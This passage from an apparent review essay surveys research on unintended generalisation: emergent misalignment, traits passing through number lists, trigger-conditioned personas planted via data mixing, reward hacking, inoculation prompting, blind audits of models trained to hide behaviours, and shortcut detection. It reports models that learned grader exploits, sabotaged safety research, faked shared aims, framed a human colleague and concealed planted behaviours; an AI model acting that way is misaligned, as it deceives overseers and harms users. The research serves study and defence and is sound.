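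Changing the learning schedule does not seem to be enough to make a model learn the narrow rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested different schedules and found that none led to a meaningfully different solution. Misalignment usually rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell.

Nadaf tested whether the broad trait exists in the model before fine-tuning. The untuned model processed the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as cautious. The differences in its internal activity lay along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated topics. When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the untuned model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

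This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something already present, at least in this model. It does not show that a model can learn the narrow rule without the broad one, because blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. In one example, a harmful answer had similarly high probabilities under the pretrained model, which had no safety training, and the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but a much lower probability under the safety-trained model. Both explanations may be partly right, since fine-tuning could strengthen an ill-willed character and also weaken the training that suppressed it.

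The timing evidence is also mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before broad misalignment became statistically detectable. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did. These findings are compatible if the broad change begins immediately but is at first too small for a test of behaviour to detect.

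### Old bird names and harmless facts

Betley and colleagues reported stranger cases in late 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name a bird species when asked, using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century.

These examples could teach a model a list of birds, as a developer might expect, but they also fit the rule "answer as someone from the 1830s would". A pretrained model has seen enough old writing to apply that rule to other subjects. A loss of safety training cannot explain this result, because safety training is not what makes a model answer as someone from the present century would.

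In another data set, 90 answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. The researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples and added a distinctive formatting instruction to only the 90 questions. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time if a question included that instruction. It also gave misaligned answers to general questions in that format 11% of the time.

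An auditor who read the 90 answers one at a time could find each of them harmless, but together they describe one man. The data set therefore supports a rule that no single example reveals, and the format determines when the model applies it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, unlike the bird names and biographical facts. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any response that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning. They call this subliminal learning, and found that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters.

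Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per animal and found that it depends on details of the training. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original table of weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are two thin tables, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used with the training lists (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) cut the rate to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

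The effect therefore looks fragile in small open models. But the original experiments also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to those models.

Here the gap arises instead from how the student reaches a good score. A person, or a model with different starting parameters, would learn from the lists only how to continue lists, so the developer's understanding of the data is accurate in the ordinary sense. But when a student with the same starting parameters as the teacher learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, the same weight changes can also make it resemble the teacher in other ways, which is how the trait enters the learned concept.

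### The same examples among different neighbours

The effect of a group of examples also depends on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. This student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody. Training on 20 times as many lists from the model told to answer in German, without the ordinary model's lists, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

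The same effect appeared with the archaic bird names, which shows that it does not require a teacher model. Fine-tuned with 600 examples addressed to Michael, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century manner in 8.1% of its answers to prompts naming him. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use raised the rate to 71.9%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple regression model as an explanation. Let w₁ be how strongly the network associates the trait with the task, such as continuing lists, and w₂ how strongly it associates the trait with the name Michael. In an invented version with 100 trait-bearing examples and m ordinary ones, training minimises

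100(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + m w₁² + w₁² + 10 w₂².

The first term pushes the two associations to add up to 1 whenever the task and the name occur together. The second penalises the trait in ordinary examples of the task, which lack the name. The last two terms penalise large weights in general, and here they penalise weight on the name more heavily than weight on the task.

With no ordinary examples, the solution is w₁ ≈ 0.90 and w₂ ≈ 0.09. The trait is tied mainly to the task, so mentioning Michael in an unrelated question has little effect. With 1,000 ordinary examples, w₁ falls to about 0.01 and w₂ rises to about 0.90, so the name alone brings out the trait. The ordinary examples contain nothing wrong, but they rule out the task as the explanation for the trait, which leaves the name.

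Developers who test a suspicious batch of data by itself can therefore wrongly conclude that it would be harmless in the full training set. Mixing in ordinary data can also hide an effect from a standard test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

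### Models that learned to exploit faulty graders

In the experiments above, researchers chose the responses that the model learned from, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses and a grader rewards them. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automatic tests. Like the key-value store that stored nothing, a program can sometimes pass these tests without doing the task, for example by exiting with a success code before any test runs. Researchers call this reward hacking.

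In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards such exploits. They told a model about some exploits, through either instructions or synthetic documents added to its earlier training, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. In unrelated tests, models that learned the exploits also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Dubiński and colleagues report that further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

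The developers wanted working programs, but the grader rewarded programs that passed its tests, so an exploit was a correct answer under the data's implicit concept. The model also learned sabotage, which nothing in the coding tasks rewarded. This second gap came from how the model generalised, perhaps because pretraining had linked cheating with ill will.

Outside researchers have reproduced the exploits more reliably than the broad misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the instructions described the exploits, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. When the models knew about the exploits only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS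 models did not.

The highest misalignment score in the runs with documents alone was 12.8%, an average over six tests. Nearly 11 of those points came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague. The model framed the colleague 65% of the time and misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of cases on any other test. In one group of runs, which combined documents and instructions, the largest model became significantly less misaligned after it learned the exploits.

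In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the exploits in the instructions. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The results could differ because of the models, the tasks or the tests. Neither team had access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments, so their experiments cannot establish how general Anthropic's result is.

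### Telling the model that exploits are acceptable

If learning to cheat leads models to misbehave in other ways because cheating implies bad character, then changing what cheating implies should reduce the other misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training instructions saying that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

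Inoculation works for the same reason as the teaching frame for insecure code. A model that cheats after being given permission is following instructions, so the rewarded behaviour is no longer evidence of bad character. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit in Llama. Golechha and colleagues found no benefit, but their misalignment rates were low and their error bars were wide. Participants in the discussion of their post agreed that this made the inoculation results hard to interpret.

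Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved of its own exploits. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

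Developers who relied on the model's stated views would have misjudged what the documents had taught it. In a separate trial, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances did adopt those stances after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

The main limitation of inoculation prompting is that the prompt used in training can still trigger the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but with it they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. Instructions to be funny when role-playing, or never to adopt unexpected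 characters, also brought the behaviour back in some models.

The behaviour can be expected to return under the original instruction, since every training example of it came with that instruction. It is harder to foresee that the opposite instruction would also bring it back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers are prompts that produce internal activity similar to that of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than the wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports much the same weakness in a variant that marks the unwanted behaviour with an invented word. Even instructions that negated the marked condition often brought the behaviour back.

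Inoculation prompting can look more selective than it is because a model can tie what it learns to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that this can happen with any fixed prompt used only in training, whatever its content. Traits that developers want to keep may then also weaken when the prompt is absent.

The problem is probably smaller in Anthropic's setting than in these experiments, because Anthropic's models learned from their own responses and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these reduces the attachment. They used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. Under that prompt, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them.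 In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, and 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning. Neither change reduced the rate to zero, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

### How well anyone can predict the side effects

If developers could predict how a trait would spread, they could correct their mental model in advance, and in one narrow case they can. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when researchers trained all of a model's parameters on unsafe medical advice, unsafe advice about home repairs increased with unsafe medical advice in a regular way across models and settings. Because this training did not use LoRA, the result also shows that broad effects do not depend on LoRA, although the transfer of traits through numbers may.

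Predicting which traits will change is harder. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on one of 24 traits at a time and measured all the others. The typical change in the other traits was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. Some of these changes were unwelcome. For example, training on 50 examples of cooperativeness made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

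The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects from descriptions of the experiment. Its forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. Repeating the same training on other models predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers also tried a simpler method without further training, in which they instructed the same model to show the trait and measured what else changed. This gave a correlation of 0.58. For now, a developer learns more from a trial run than from reasoning about what the examples ought to teach, even with help from a current frontier model.

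### From small fine-tuning sets to full-scale training

Like the experiments with planted cues, these do not show how often the effects occur when a company trains a model for release, because researchers usually chose data in which every example encouraged the same behavior. Real training sets contain many kinds of data, and a harmful batch would be a small part of the whole. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two open models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary conversations as half of the data. Only one of the six resulting models became clearly misaligned on general questions, at a rate of 18%.

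That low number is only partly reassuring, because mixing can leave misbehaviour that appears only in response to particular cues. It also does not establish whether a larger mixture is safer or more dangerous than a small one. Full-scale training differs from these experiments in the amount and variety of data, the order of its stages and how much safety training surrounds the harmful examples. Experiments that change one small data set at the end of training cannot measure the combined effect of these differences.

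Most of the models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are several generations behind OpenAI's current models. Hunter and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, but they used it to make forecasts and did not fine-tune it. It is hard to extrapolate from size alone, because Schreiber and Goldstein found the strongest effects in the largest open models they trained on insecure code, while Golechha and colleagues found some of the highest rates in their smallest models after reward hacking.

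Anthropic's study most closely resembles full-scale training because it used the company's own training tasks. But the researchers first gave the model knowledge of the exploits, which made it more likely to find and use them. The study therefore measures what happens once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training would teach a model to do so.

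## Tests of methods for finding the gap

Held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut that also works on the held-out data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. They chose the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network classified 99% of the held-out images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers from each hospital and diagnosis, it classified 55.3% correctly overall and 9.2% in the worst of the four combinations.

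On the 200 held-out images, a rule that used only the hospital would score 98% and a perfect rule would score 100%, a difference of only four images. A developer who saw a score of 98% could not tell whether the four errors came from hard cases, wrong labels or a shortcut that failed only on those images.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues, who used stress tests to compare networks trained with different seeds, describe three kinds. Some invented results for the forum's comment filter show what each can reveal:

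- The team can split its results by subgroup. Suppose the filter is right about 950 of 1,000 held-out comments. This could mean 882 of 900 comments from established members (98%) but only 68 of 100 from new members.
- The team can test on shifted data, such as comments from another forum. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the filter depends on something that has changed, but the total does not show what.
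- The team can use matched pairs that differ in one respect. It might take 100 acceptable comments and add a mild swear word to each. If the filter removes 3 of the originals and 40 of the altered versions, the added word must have caused the difference.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) ran a test of the third kind on Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. They varied how many training birds appeared on the background unusual for their kind, then tested the network on the same birds against both backgrounds.

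| Training birds on the unusual background | Land birds on land | Land birds on water | Water birds on water | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

With an even mixture, the background made almost no difference. At 5%, moving water birds onto land halved the network's accuracy on them. The network that had never seen a water bird on land still got 22% of them right. A rule based only on the background would have got them all wrong, so the network had also learned something about the birds.

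Matched pairs can also expose cues that are too rare to affect overall accuracy. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) measures how often adding a pattern to a test image noticeably raises the probability of a chosen class. One to three training images with the pattern, out of at least 50,000, were enough for a network to learn to associate the pattern with the class.

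Each kind of test requires someone to choose the subgroup, the new data or the alteration. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that tests that alter the input generally need an expert to pick the relevant change.

### Comparing networks, mapping inputs and probing for concepts

Researchers can train several networks on the same data and compare them to look for problems without choosing a cue to test. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a version by Hinns and colleagues that compares the networks' answers and explanations of those answers. As in the seed study, agreement between the networks does not rule out a shared shortcut.

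Many explanations take the form of a map that shows how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to unit j, whose relevance is Rⱼ, then unit i receives

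Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 6 for "smiling", with 4 points from one unit and 2 from another. The first unit depends equally on the mouth and on a watermark in the corner, and the second depends only on the watermark. The mouth then receives 2 points and the watermark 4, which suggests that the network relies mostly on the watermark.

Such maps work best when the cue and the intended feature are in different places. In the cancer images, the colour covers the same pixels as the tissue, so a map that highlights those pixels cannot show which of the two the network used. A counterfactual image can sometimes tell them apart. A program makes one by changing the picture as little as possible until the network changes its answer. The network may be using the right feature if the person in the photograph starts to smile, but it probably isn't if only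 the watermark darkens.

Probing tests for a concept that a person has named. The developer collects images with and without the concept, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and records the activity they produce in one layer of the network. A simple classifier finds the direction v that best separates the two sets of activity. The developer then measures how a small step in that direction would change the score for a class:

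sensitivity = (gradient of the class score) · v.

The second step matters because a network can detect the tag without using it. If the classifier separates the images but the sensitivity is zero, the network's activity contains information about the tag, but small changes in that information don't affect the score.

### Grouping errors and explanations

Developers can also collect the examples that a network gets wrong and look for what they have in common. This requires enough errors to form a pattern. Seven of the nine networks that Delzer and Bender trained made no errors on their training data, because they had memorised the few examples that broke the shortcut. In most of the data sets, the 200 held-out images included only two from each rare combination.

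Some methods avoid this problem by using errors from early in training, before the network has memorised the exceptions. These methods assume, as Le and colleagues note, that the examples an early network gets wrong are the ones without the misleading cue. But hard pictures and wrong labels also cause errors, as Guo's study of filtered test sets showed.

Another approach, spectral relevance analysis, groups explanations instead of errors. It makes an explanation map for each image and groups images with similar maps. A person then inspects each group and decides whether it reflects a sensible rule.

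Delzer and Bender tested this method on nine data sets with known cues and obtained usable groups for all four combinations of class and cue in only five of them. The method worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. In one data set of faces, it placed 30 pictures in the group "not smiling, with a strong watermark", but only 6 of them belonged there. When the cue was a person's gender, they could not get any usable groups.

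Even to get these results, the researchers had to draw the groups by hand after trying many settings, because automatic grouping almost never worked. They doubt that someone who did not know the cue could have done the same.

The method found two patterns that nobody had planted. One was a black bar across some of the hospital images, all of healthy tissue, and the other was the background colour in portraits. Both counted against the method in the trial because they were not the intended answers, but a developer might have found them useful. The researchers had no labels for these patterns and did not measure how much the networks relied on them.

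### Scoring single neurons

Le and colleagues also looked inside networks for neurons that respond to a cue. Their neuron spurious score needs a mask, an outline of the cue in each image. For each neuron, they map the part of the image that affects it most and calculate what share of that area lies inside the mask. The score is the average share over N images:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (area of neuron i's focus inside the mask in image j) / (total area of its focus).

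Suppose a neuron's focus covers 100 pixels in each of two images, and 90 of those pixels are on the cue in the first image and 60 in the second. The neuron's score is the average of the two fractions, (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. Le and colleagues count any score above 0.7 as high.

Researchers tested the score on networks that classified skin lesions. In the training data, coloured patches appeared next to 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. A convolutional network recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 37% of those with one. When the researchers disconnected the neurons with high scores, the network still recognised only 40% of malignant lesions with a patch, so those neurons explained little of the problem.

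Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the same figure to 71%, although the average neuron score barely changed. The network still detected the patches but had learned to combine its neurons differently. A vision transformer had a lower average score than the convolutional network (0.23 compared with 0.40) but recognised only 16% of malignant lesions with a patch. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a cue, especially in transformers, where neurons tend to respond to areas spread across the image.

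*DiG-IN* (2023) outlines the object in an image and flags neurons that respond mostly to what lies outside it. The developer does not have to know the misleading cue in advance, but still has to work out which part of the background matters. The method also cannot flag a misleading cue on the object itself.

### Explanations when the user does not suspect the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help someone who does not know what to look for. They planted a text tag, stripes or a blurred background as a cue in X-rays and pictures of dogs. They confirmed with matched pairs that the faulty networks used the cue and the clean ones did not.

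The researchers then compared the networks' maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For hand X-rays with a tag, a basic type of map from the faulty network scored 0.65, so someone who suspected the tag could see it highlighted. But the clean network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56 on the same X-rays. For the dog pictures, the clean network scored higher than the faulty one, 0.76 compared with 0.71. A developer who suspected the tag might think the map confirmed it, whether or not the network used the tag.

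Developers who do not know about a cue may inspect only images that lack it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the faulty and clean networks' maps clearly differed, with a similarity of 0.37, but Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reliably reveal an unknown cue. The difference is hard to use because a developer rarely has a clean network for comparison. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) also found that maps differ even between clean networks trained in the same way, though they differed more when one network had learned a shortcut.

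*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still help detect unknown cues. It compares explanations from faulty and clean networks, so it measures whether they contain a trace of the fault. A person with only the faulty network might not recognise that trace.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw only its predictions, while others also saw maps, concept scores or the training images that had most influenced an answer. Among participants who were not warned about possible cues, the median rating of the faulty network was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each type of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network.

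When participants were warned, the median rating fell to 2 with concept scores but stayed at 3 with the other two explanations. Part of this drop may have been general caution, because the warning also lowered the clean network's rating from 4 to 3 among people who saw concept scores. Only about half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, so specialists might do better.

### Blind audits of language models

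In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams, with different levels of access, try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. The researchers did not tell it which behaviour to look for. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

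| What the agent could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many automatic prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
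| Chat, and changes to internal activity intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to the model's internal activity. Tools with this access helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse on average than chat alone on models trained more strongly not to confess. The "honest" models often reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

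One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An auditor who asks for feedback would see nothing unusual, and the agent rarely found this behaviour through chat. When the agent had the model write messages as the user, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. It then succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

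The agent did not always draw the right conclusion from the evidence. Another model wrote programs that contained the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder identified internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A stronger agent might have made the connection, since the one used, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

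These success rates count an audit as successful even if nine of its guesses were wrong. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the trial cannot show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool finds it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 small models to follow the same hidden decision rules with a method that damaged their general abilities less. They then tested the logit lens, which translates activity partway through a model into the words most likely at that point. The lens's ability to recover the hidden rules improved most in the models whose general abilities improved most. Trials on damaged models may therefore make this tool look worse than it is. Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look better than it is, because some training methods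 leave obvious traces in a model's activity that a naturally acquired fault might not.

### Tools that propose what to suspect

Most of these tools test a suspicion that a developer already has. The developer has to supply a subgroup for subgroup tests, an alteration for matched pairs, a concept for concept probes, and an outline of the cue for the neuron score. A developer with a mistaken idea of the data or the purpose is likely to choose the wrong ones. For example, the forum's team thinks of abuse as insults and threats, so it may test many kinds of insult and never try sly mockery.

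Some newer tools search for patterns that nobody has suggested, as the tool for reading preference labels does. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers in which a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes recurring surface patterns that should not matter to the task, and writes a short program to detect each one. Developers can use the programs to count how often a pattern occurs with each label, and another language model alters texts for testing. *SPELUNKA* (2026) does something similar for models that connect images and text. It captions images automatically and has a language model suggest associations. It often did better than earlier methods at finding features that predicted which images a model would retrieve.

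These tools widen the search but create more false alarms. Suppose a tool proposes 200 patterns, of which the network uses four. If a follow-up test detects 90% of the patterns the network uses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag on average about 3.6 real patterns and 9.8 false ones. The tools are also biased towards patterns that a language model can put into words, so they may miss a faint texture.

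In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how often GPT-6 Astra detected faulty models and how often it raised false alarms. They trained eight models, including two neural networks, to predict the outcomes of stroke patients, and made 24 faulty copies. Each copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of one risk factor or had one implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It received only the predictions for inputs it chose and was not told which models were faulty.

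The method found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, including every audit of a faulty neural network. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real behavior that was too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model.

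Checking the reports made them much more useful. The planted fault came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits. In the 24 audits of clean models, the first problem listed passed the check only 6 times. A developer who checked only the first item would therefore have confirmed a problem in at least 94% of audits of faulty models and in 25% of audits of clean ones.

The task was easier than a real search. The faults were large, and the researchers added them to the models' outputs instead of having the models learn them. The instructions also named the three kinds of fault to look for, and a short program written with the same knowledge found all 24 faults. The trial therefore does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of fault that nobody had described to it.

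Liu and Yang also asked the auditor to list relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect. Of the 601 it found in the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the stroke trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Checking them first against the training patients raised the 11% to 33%.

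## Trials of methods for narrowing the gap

A developer who has found a fault, perhaps with one of the tools above, can try to correct the data, the training or the team's idea of the purpose. A remedy helps only with the step it changes. If the forum's team trains the comment filter for longer on the same labels, the filter still won't remove sly mockery, because the labels mark it as acceptable.

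### Writing down what the data should contain

When a team writes down what its data are for, it can more easily notice when the data stop serving that purpose. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) proposes five documents for each data set, modelled on those used in software engineering. The first is a requirements specification, which lists who needs the data, for what uses and with what properties. The others are a design document, a diary of decisions, a testing report and a maintenance plan. At CarCorp, a requirements specification would have defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer can finance, and a reviewer could have checked the credit-score label against that definition. The documents take staff time to write, and the paper does not test whether they lead to better networks.

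Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can help a team work out what the requirements should be. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, describe three workshops in which two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers drew a diagram for a system that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow enough to cause a cooling fault:

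vibration ← broken blade → cooling fault.

Vibration therefore often accompanies a cooling fault without causing it or resulting from it, so a network could learn to use vibration as a shortcut. The group derived five requirements from the diagram. The training data must include motors that vibrate but cool properly, cooling faults at different room temperatures, and realistic sensor noise. The network must take temperature, magnetic flux and vibration as inputs, and must not detect faults from vibration alone.

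Engineers can also test the diagram's predictions. It implies that vibration and room temperature are unrelated, so a correlation between them during use would be a sign that conditions had changed. But a diagram contains only what the people who drew it know, and there is no settled way to tell when it contains enough. Heyn and colleagues did not measure whether their requirements improved a trained network.

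### Clinicians' expectations as constraints

Experts can also impose their knowledge directly on a model. The prostate-cancer study *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* used the records of 85,432 patients to predict whether they would be alive ten years after treatment. Ordinary models learned relationships that doctors would reject. For example, predicted survival sometimes rose with cancer stage.

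The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They settled on nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which survival should never rise. They then trained a model f under the constraint that, if patients x and x′ differ only in one of these features and x′ has the higher value,

f(x′) ≤ f(x).

The model had an AUC of 0.77 both with and without the constraints. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. The constraints improved the score when there were only 100 or 200 training patients and made no difference with more. With large training sets, the two models still made different predictions but performed equally well on held-out data, so choosing between them required the clinicians' knowledge.

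Constraints that contradicted clinical experience lowered performance, so the data could reveal some wrong expectations but could not confirm the right ones. Equal scores do not show that the constrained model was closer to the truth.

In a second experiment, six clinicians compared explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients. The more the explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the constrained model, with each extra unit of difference multiplying the odds by about 1.34. This suggests that clinicians could help select models by comparing their explanations, although only one clinician saw each patient's explanations.

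The main model consisted of decision trees, but a small neural network showed the same kind of irregularity. Similar constraints exist for neural networks. The main drawback is the time experts must spend. This kind of constraint also specifies only the direction of an effect, not its size.

### Changing the examples

The obvious remedy for labels that record the wrong thing, such as the health-care costs in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit, is to relabel the data. If the labels are correct but a shortcut also predicts them, developers have to change the mix of training examples.

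Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how the mixture of typical and unusual backgrounds in training affects accuracy on Waterbirds, the pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. They divided the test images into four groups by bird and background and reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. With ordinary training, it was 38.4% when no training birds appeared on the unusual background, 73.8% when 5% did, and 91.9% when half did.

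Unusual examples are often expensive to collect, so some researchers make them artificially. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives pictures new backgrounds, and *SAGE* (2026) uses generated images to fill in underrepresented groups. Someone still has to decide that the background should not affect the answer. Swapping also requires a program to separate the object from its background, and a cue such as the colour of a tissue sample can't be separated from the sample in this way.

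Data from several sources can help if the shortcut works differently in each. Suppose comments containing a certain slang word are abusive 80% of the time in one forum and 30% in another. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that let the same final classifier work well in every source, so it discourages the network from relying on that word. If the figure is 80% in both forums, comments from the second do not help to identify the shortcut, however many there are. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that IRM does not need labels for the shortcut but does need sources in which the shortcut's link with the answer varies.

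*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes LISA, a method that blends pairs of training examples. The examples in each pair have the same label but different sources, or different labels but the same source.

### Training for the worst-off group
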